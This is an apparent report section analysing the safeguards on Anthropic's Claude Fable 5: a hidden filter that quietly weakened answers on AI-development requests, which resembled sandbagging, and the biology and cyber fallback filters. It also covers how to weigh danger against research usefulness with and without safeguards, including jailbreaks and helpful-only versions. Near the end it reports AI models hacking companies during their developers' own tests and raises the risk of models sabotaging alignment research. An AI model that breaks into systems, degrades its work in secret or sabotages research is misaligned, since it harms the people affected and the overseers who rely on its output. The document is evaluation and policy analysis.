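Anthropic gave three examples of the filter's narrow targets: pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading a training run across many machines, and the design of AI chips. It said the filter shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

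The filter alarmed people because Anthropic would deliberately make Fable 5's answers to flagged requests less effective without telling the user. The company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card.

This design would have badly misled anyone measuring research usefulness. The compliance rate would have stayed at 100% while accuracy fell, which would have looked just like sandbagging even though the developer had caused it. An evaluator would have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at building training infrastructure.

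### The critics and the reversal

Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to withholding the model's help at all. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power.

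Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a related worry that academics wouldn't be able to benchmark the model or use it for AI research in the public interest.

Some reactions were less hostile. Andrej Karpathy, a founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release a big step forward but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Lambert was less critical of the cyber and biology filters, writing in Interconnects that they could frustrate users but that Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them.

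The day after the launch, Anthropic backed down and apologised. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity. By June 11, it had rewritten the system card to match.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the filter. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

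That argument has some force, and it means the reversal had a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible filter. The 0.03% estimate describes the hidden version, so the share of traffic affected may have risen after the change. Visible fallback is still better for research, because a user who knows that Opus answered can reword the request or use a different model.

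The change settled the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, because Anthropic's staff can still use the stronger model for work that outsiders can't use it for. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the developers it slows down, and on how much it slows them down when they can use other companies' models. Willison welcomed the end of the hidden limits but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction.

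Neyshabur's complaint fits the biology filter better than the filter he was criticising. Training a small model to study Alzheimer's disease doesn't require a frontier pretraining pipeline or a new chip, although a filter could still flag the work by mistake. The biology filter was much more likely to flag it because that filter covered almost all of biology at launch.

### What biologists lost

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Much legitimate biology involves dangerous materials. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can present the work as this kind of research. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for all users by weeks or months.

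Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, said that the filters would mistakenly send some legitimate science requests to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The day after the launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model.

When the filter flagged a question, a working biologist lost the difference in performance between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On the three harmless biology tests compared earlier, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6 to 8 points. If the filter had flagged every question, lifting it would have raised the scores by 10 to 15%. In that case, an API user with no fallback would have scored zero with the filter on.

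The loss may have been greater in open-ended work. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also reported that its protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5. Both results come from Anthropic's own staff, and the second doesn't show how fast the designers would have been with Opus 4.8.

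On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dual-use research. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks.

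Professional researchers gained much less. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic later described the 85% figure more narrowly, as a drop in how often the filter caught harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so a virologist could have seen no improvement.

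The update also means a biology score for Fable 5 needs a test date. The weights didn't change in August, but a test of basic biology could have produced a higher score that month than in July.

### Where matters stand with Fable 5.2

Anthropic has kept all of these restrictions in some form. The table compares the filters on Fable 5 at launch with those on Fable 5.2, which it released in November.

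| Area | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.2 | Access program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive tasks and finding vulnerabilities go to Opus 4.8 | Offensive techniques go to Opus 4.8 | Cyber Verification Program |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests go to Opus 4.8 | Much dual-use research goes to Opus 5 | Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Distillation | Suspected attempts go to Opus 4.8 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer | None listed |
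| AI development | Hidden weakening, soon replaced by fallback to Opus 4.8 | A narrow set of tasks goes to Opus 5 | None listed |

The cyber filter has become less restrictive for defenders. Since Fable 5.1, the public model has been able to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic said in September that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from this filter.

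Anthropic's help page still doesn't recommend Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers can apply for Mythos through the life sciences program, which began with a few participants. Anthropic had expanded it by November. The loss of usefulness in biology therefore now depends on whether a researcher has approval, since equally honest researchers without it don't get the same help.

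Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a protein design score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so Mythos 5.2, the strongest model, isn't far ahead on this test. But flagged biology requests fall back to the older Opus 5, which has its own safeguards, so the small gap doesn't mean the fallback is nearly as good as Mythos 5.2.

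The same page's safeguards section mentions cybersecurity and biology but not AI development. The help page lists AI development and gives distributed training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips as examples. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but neither list is complete, so Anthropic may still filter them.

### The same weights with and without filters

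Anthropic has published a few scores for both products on tests that aren't about weapons or hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agentic scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%.

The 5.1-point difference on the coding test would mean that relaxing the filters raised the score by about 9%, far more than the 1% rise in the invented research test. Part of the 5.1 points could be due to chance, and Anthropic gives no standard error for the coding test. The 0.7-point difference on the science test is too small to distinguish from chance, since Anthropic puts the standard error on that test at 3.5 to 4.5 points for its September models.

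Removing a safeguard therefore makes a model more useful for any research the safeguard covers. In biology that includes a large part of professional work, while in AI development it includes only certain engineering tasks, which a broad benchmark might hardly test. The claim that removing safeguards raises danger scores without changing research scores was roughly right for trained refusals in most of the earlier cases. For filters, whether the claim holds depends on where the developer sets their boundaries, and Anthropic moved the boundaries of three of Fable's four filters within three months of launch.

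### How much alignment research the filter catches

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much alignment research the AI development filter affects. The 0.03% estimate doesn't show this, because it is a share of all traffic and alignment research is probably a tiny part of that. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns alignment research. The filter would catch 3% of those requests if they made up a tenth of everything it flagged, and 15% if they made up half.

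The figure is probably low, judging by the listed targets. Most alignment researchers study or adapt existing models, and they can test a model's honesty or examine its internal activity without designing a chip. Anthropic also says that false positives are rarer for this filter and the biology and distillation filters than for its others, but it gives no rates.

Its test of coding requests for safety research, described in the previous section, suggests the same thing, since Fable 5 did only slightly worse than Mythos 5. But Anthropic published that result with the original system card, when the filter still secretly weakened answers, and a test that counts refusals could have missed that effect entirely.

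There are also reasons to expect a higher figure. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much alignment work, is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's filters have often caught harmless requests. Some safety work also falls within the filters' targets. For example, removing hazardous text before pretraining, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, means working on a pretraining pipeline.

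Fable's biology and cyber filters may affect safety researchers more than its AI development filter does. Researchers who write tests of dangerous biology or hacking would probably lose Fable's help even if the AI development filter never flagged them.

The API returns the category of each block, so an outside researcher could cheaply produce a first estimate by sending Fable a varied set of real alignment tasks with fallback switched off and counting how many each filter stopped.

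## Comparing danger and usefulness on the same version of a model

To weigh a model's danger against its research usefulness, an evaluator needs scores for both from the same version of the model, and companies seldom publish them. The closest proposal is from Bowen and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that companies should report dangerous-capability results both before and after adding safeguards. They didn't ask for research scores, but companies could include those by adding just a second row of numbers.

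### Why one result isn't enough

Testing a model without safeguards estimates the worst case, in which attackers find a jailbreak, steal the weights, or retrain the model through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. Testing the product as sold, with its safeguards on, gives only a minimum estimate of what people can get from it, because they keep finding new jailbreaks.

Bowen and colleagues judge a model by both results together.

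| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks dangerous ability | Probably safe to offer as a service, or even as open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger successor |
| Has dangerous ability | Possibly safe as a restricted service with well-guarded weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

A developer might see little need to test how often a model refuses if the model can't do serious harm even without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing anyway, because the developer will probably rely on the same safeguards for its next, more capable model and should find out early whether they work. This is a good reason for the developer to run the test, but it matters less to a regulator who only has to decide about the current model.

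Another objection is that a helpful-only version made just for testing is one more dangerous model that someone could steal. The proposal relies on strict security and restricted access to address this, so it works only for companies that have both.

### The trial on four models

The researchers tried the scheme on four leading models of the time, using the chemistry tests described at the start of the report. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the team's shorter write-up, sets the limits at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and calls both arbitrary.

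| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Over both limits |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Over the accuracy limit only |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Under both |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Under both |

On these results, OpenAI would need better safeguards for GPT-4o before releasing it, but for o1 it could concentrate on protecting the weights. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four models would meet it, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a reason for concern about its successors. The hypothetical model from the start of the report, with 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, is exactly at both limits.

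The compliance results are uncertain because the test had only 39 requests. The model complied with five of them, or 13%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, so it could be above or below the limit. The trial also didn't measure how well the refusals resisted jailbreaks, although Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies test this too.

The researchers had no helpful-only versions of the four models, so they checked their approach by making them for five Llama models. Making the 8B model helpful-only cut its refusals of dangerous requests from 80% to 8% and barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy, which went from 54% to 52%. By the two-factor formula, the share of dangerous requests it answered correctly should have risen more than fourfold, but it fell from 18% to 15%.

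The researchers rightly distrust that last measurement. Their automatic marker credited the original 3B model with correct answers to 18% of the requests, even though the model had refused 84% of them. So although the trial shows that ability and compliance can be measured separately, it doesn't confirm that multiplying them predicts how much help an attacker would actually get.

### Whether companies now report both

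In early 2025, hardly any AI companies published test results for the same model both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but had not said how often they still refused, and Google had tested only the safeguarded Gemini 1.5. Meta had published only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice did ask companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

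OpenAI later came close to a full set of results with gpt-oss. It ran its biology tests and its AI research tests on both the released model and a version without refusals. Anthropic now reports results for both versions of a model on some tests but not others, as its system cards from July and September 2026 show.

| Test | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns, Opus 5 | Refused | Well below the capability needed |
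| Hacking, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No scores | Scores with filters off |
| Known biological weapons, Mythos 5.1 | No scores | Scores, several from a helpful-only snapshot |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% with filters off |

Anthropic says it left out Fable 5.1's hacking scores because the filters triggered consistently on every hacking test. The fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, then took over, so the results were "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's own. This explanation is useful, but it doesn't give outsiders a measurement they can check.

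The vocabulary is also still a problem. Bowen and colleagues complained in 2025 that companies used terms like "without guardrails" for models that still refused. In its September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive safeguards in another. The model is not helpful-only in either case, because it keeps its trained refusals, as Mythos 5 does.

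### The table of four numbers

Adding research usefulness to the proposal gives four numbers. For the invented model, they are:

| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous test | 12% | 60% |
| Research test | 49.5% | 50% |
| Danger divided by usefulness | 0.24 | 1.2 |

The ratio rises about fivefold, although the model's ability is the same in both columns. The two-factor formula explains why. Removing all refusals, with accuracy unchanged, gives:

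*ratio without safeguards = ratio with safeguards × (research compliance rate ÷ hazardous compliance rate)*

Here the multiplier is 99 ÷ 20, or 4.95. It doesn't include accuracy, so the rise depends only on how often the model refused each kind of request.

The research score without safeguards is an easy check on the helpful-only version, even though it barely differs from the score with them. Bowen and colleagues define a model without safeguards as one that is at least about as capable as the released model wherever neither refuses. If the research score fell from 49.5% to 43% without safeguards, the helpful-only version would not meet that definition, and its danger score would probably be too low as well.

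### Mixing the columns

Companies often test danger on a helpful-only version of a model and research usefulness on the ordinary one. In the invented example, this has almost no effect on the ratio of danger to usefulness, because the ordinary version refuses so little research. The ratio is 60 divided by 49.5, or 1.21, instead of 1.2.

Testing one model with safeguards and the next without them distorts the comparison much more. Suppose the invented model's successor scores 63% on the hazardous test and 60% on the research test, both without safeguards. The ratio of the hazardous score to the research score has fallen from 1.2 to 1.05, so usefulness has grown faster than danger. An evaluator who had tested the first model with safeguards would see the ratio rise from 0.24 to 1.05, and would report that the balance had become more than four times worse when it had improved.

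People make a similar mistake about usefulness. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. Within a day, an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights hadn't changed and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, so the users were comparing the same model with different safeguards.

### Percentages on different tests

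A percentage depends on which questions the test includes, so even in the same column, a ratio of 1.2 doesn't mean that a model is 20% more dangerous than it is useful. If 300 easy questions were added to the invented hazardous test and the model got them all right, its score would rise from 60% to 69% and the ratio from 1.2 to 1.38, with no change in the model.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 has an example within a single field. The model scored 58% on the multiple-choice virology test, more than twice the expert average of 22.1%. It scored 81% on a long virology task, barely above the 80% that Anthropic considers notable. On the DNA-screening test, it fully succeeded for one target out of ten, while even Anthropic's lower threshold for concern requires success on all ten. The 58% is therefore more impressive than the 81%, at least relative to the standard Anthropic set for each test.

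It makes more sense to compare each score with a standard on its own test, such as expert performance or a limit set in advance. Results from real use are easier still to interpret. Uplift trials provide them for danger, and METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work provides one for research usefulness. Dividing one by the other would still be meaningless, but a decision-maker can learn from each on its own.

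### The closest real example

Fable and Mythos have the same weights with different filters, so Anthropic's scores can fill in most of a real four-number table for two generations. The danger row gives the share of attempts that produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser. Fable's figures in this row are estimates based on Opus 4.8's 8.8%, because Opus 4.8 takes over when the filters trigger. The research row gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and speeding up code on graphics chips.

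| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | about 9% | 88.4% | about 9% | 98.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 45% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Ratio | 0.21 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

Lifting the filters raised the ratio about tenfold in the newer generation, more than in the invented example. It also raised the research score by 5.1 points. That gap is probably real, because the system card gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each Terminal-Bench score and both versions attempted the same tasks. paddo attributes the gap to cyber filters that triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking.

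In a long project, a filter has many chances to switch a turn to a fallback model. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on rebuilding existing programs, with Opus 5 as the fallback, Opus 5 handled less than 1% of the turns but at least one turn in 72% of the attempts.

The ratio fell between the two generations, both with and without filters. This is weak evidence that usefulness grew faster than danger, because Mythos 5 had already scored 88.4% on the Firefox test and had little room to improve. On another hacking test, which starts from software with no known flaws, the number of complete successes rose from 13 to 17, or 31%. Mythos's Terminal-Bench score rose by about 35%, so the ratio of danger to usefulness hardly changed when measured with this second hacking test.

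None of this measures alignment research, and Terminal-Bench is only a rough substitute. Mythos also keeps its trained refusals, so its columns don't show what a thief could do with the weights.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The invented example assumes that refusals were removed cleanly, that the model refused almost no research requests, and that both tests received equal effort. Changing one assumption at a time shows whether each change raises or lowers the ratio.

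| Change | Hazardous | Research | Ratio | Ratio before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% jailbreak tax on both tests | 55.4% | 46.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 7.7% jailbreak tax on the hazardous test only | 55.4% | 49.5% | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 30% refusals on research, with safeguards | 12% | 35% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 30% refusals on research, danger from the helpful-only version | 60% | 35% | 1.71 | 1.21 |
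| Extra training for the hazardous test only | 66% | 50% | 1.32 | 1.2 |

In the first two rows, the evaluators use a jailbreak that gets every question answered but lowers the model's accuracy by 7.7%, the average loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. If they jailbreak the model for both tests, the loss cancels out and the ratio stays at 1.2. In practice, they would probably jailbreak it only for the hazardous test, which makes the model look slightly safer than it is.

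The loss doesn't cancel if it differs between the tests. Jailbreaks lower scores far more on long tasks with tools, by about 40% on average in Anthropic's biology test. If the research test were like that one and the hazardous test used short questions, the research score would fall to 30% and the ratio would rise to 1.85.

When a model refuses research requests, its research score falls, which raises the ratio of its danger score to its research score. At a refusal rate of 30%, half what UK AISI found for two Claude models on its safety research tasks, removing the refusals would raise the research score from 35% to 50%. The ratio on a helpful-only version would still be 1.2. The most misleading figure is 1.71, which comes from dividing the helpful-only version's danger score by the ordinary version's research score. The same comparison caused no problem when the model refused only 1% of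 research requests.

In the last row, extra work on the hazardous skill adds 6 points to its score, about what browsing and biology training together added to gpt-oss's average biology score. The ratio rises by a tenth because the evaluators put more work into the hazardous skill than into research. If similar work on research raised the research score by 5 points, the ratio would return to 1.2.

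### Which version each user has

Different people have different versions of a model, so no single column of results applies to everyone. This table matches each main group to the results that fit it best.

| User | Usual version | Danger score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Filters and refusals on | Public product, allowing for jailbreaks | Public product |
| Vetted customers | Some filters lifted, refusals on | Filters off in the approved field | Filters off in the approved field |
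| Researchers inside labs | Often filters off | Filters off, or helpful-only if they use one | The version they work with |
| Thieves of the weights | Anything they can turn it into | Helpful-only, perhaps with extra training | None that counts as a benefit |

Anthropic lifts its biology and cyber filters through separate programs, so a vetted customer usually still has some filters in place. In a table of dangerous capabilities, a biologist's version of the model could therefore be unfiltered in the biology row but filtered in the cyber row.

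Less is known about which versions of the models researchers use inside the labs. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in a briefing that labs often run their models internally with safeguards off, and that published tests may not represent how the labs use them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged cases where safeguards were off. OpenAI deliberately left them off during a test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the public product's monitoring and filters when they hacked three companies during testing.

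Contractors don't fit neatly into any of the four groups. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced its filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but didn't run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026. During those eleven months, applying the public product's score to all outside users would have underestimated what some of them could get from the model.

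A model's usefulness for research can itself be a danger if the model is stolen. A rival developer might steal it to speed up its own AI research, and the theft would be worse if the model had a high research score.

### The dispute over inflated danger

Some people think that scores without safeguards are the right measure of danger, and others think that they exaggerate it.

The first group can point out that safeguards are easy to lose. A developer can't recall stolen weights or add a filter to them, and newer models lose little accuracy under a good jailbreak. Safeguards also change after release, as when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August. They may not cover everyone either, as the contractors' chats showed. None of these things changes the model's ability. Anthropic takes this view in its own hacking tests, saying that the unfiltered model's capability is most relevant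 to its risk assessment.

The opposing view is that danger should be measured on the product as sold, with its safeguards, because most people who want to misuse a model can't steal its weights and don't have a strong jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, which was already available. It calls jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, and hasn't found a jailbreak of critical severity. On this view, it is false to say that the version of Fable 5.1 people can buy writes working exploits 98% of the time.

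Records of real misuse support parts of both arguments. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Fable and Mythos. That fits the idea that heavy filters keep attackers away from the best model. But the public could use Fable for less than three months of that period, and the report can only include misuse that Anthropic detected. The cases also show that attackers get real help from models trained to refuse such requests.

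Both sides could accept the same four numbers. They disagree about how likely the safeguards are to fail, which none of the numbers measures. A simple formula combines the two danger scores:

*expected score = (chance of failure × score without safeguards) + (chance they hold × score with safeguards)*

If the invented model's safeguards fail for 10% of attackers, attackers score 16.8% on average, much closer to 12% than to 60%. This supports the view that the 60% is inflated, at least for ordinary misuse such as fraud, where total harm depends on what many attackers can do.

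An average is much less reassuring when one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. If 100 people try to get past the safeguards and each has an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. Someone who finds a jailbreak can also share it with the rest. For mass-casualty weapons, the score without safeguards is therefore the better guide to how bad a failure would be, and the company needs strong evidence that failures are very rare before it relies on the lower score with safeguards. So the third test in the 2025 proposal, which measures how well safeguards resist attack, matters as much as the two danger scores.

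### Choosing a model for alignment research

Suppose a lab decides that a model is worth using for alignment research if it scores at least 45% on the invented research test, and too dangerous if it scores above 40% on the hazardous one. With safeguards, the invented model meets both requirements, scoring 49.5% on the research test and 12% on the hazardous one. Without safeguards, it is just as useful but too dangerous, scoring 60% on the hazardous test. Which result the lab should rely on depends on who would use the model and how.

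Outside researchers could get nearly all of the benefit from the guarded product, as long as its filters don't block their work and its safeguards hold up. If the model refused 30% of research requests, its research score would be 35% and it would no longer be worth using. The lab could then lift the restrictions for vetted researchers. The version they used would have a higher danger score, but fewer people would have access to it and the lab would know who they were.

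Publishing the weights would be a mistake by the lab's own standard. The research score would rise by half a point, while anyone could remove the refusals and get a model that scores 60% on danger. Someone who judged the release by the guarded product's 12% danger score would approve it.

For a model used inside the lab, the 60% is the right measure of what a thief would gain, but a poor measure of the extra risk of using the model for alignment research. The lab takes on the risk of theft when it trains and stores the model, and leaving the model unused doesn't remove that risk. Using the model adds danger if it gives more people access to the weights or to an unfiltered version. The lab should weigh that added danger against the research it would get.

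A model can also be dangerous without being misused. In the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, the models acted during the companies' own tests, with no outside attacker directing them. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't address deceptive or otherwise misaligned models. A model could score 12% on the hazardous test and still sabotage alignment research, so a lab that hands this research to an AI needs separate evidence that it won't, such as results from UK AISI's tests.
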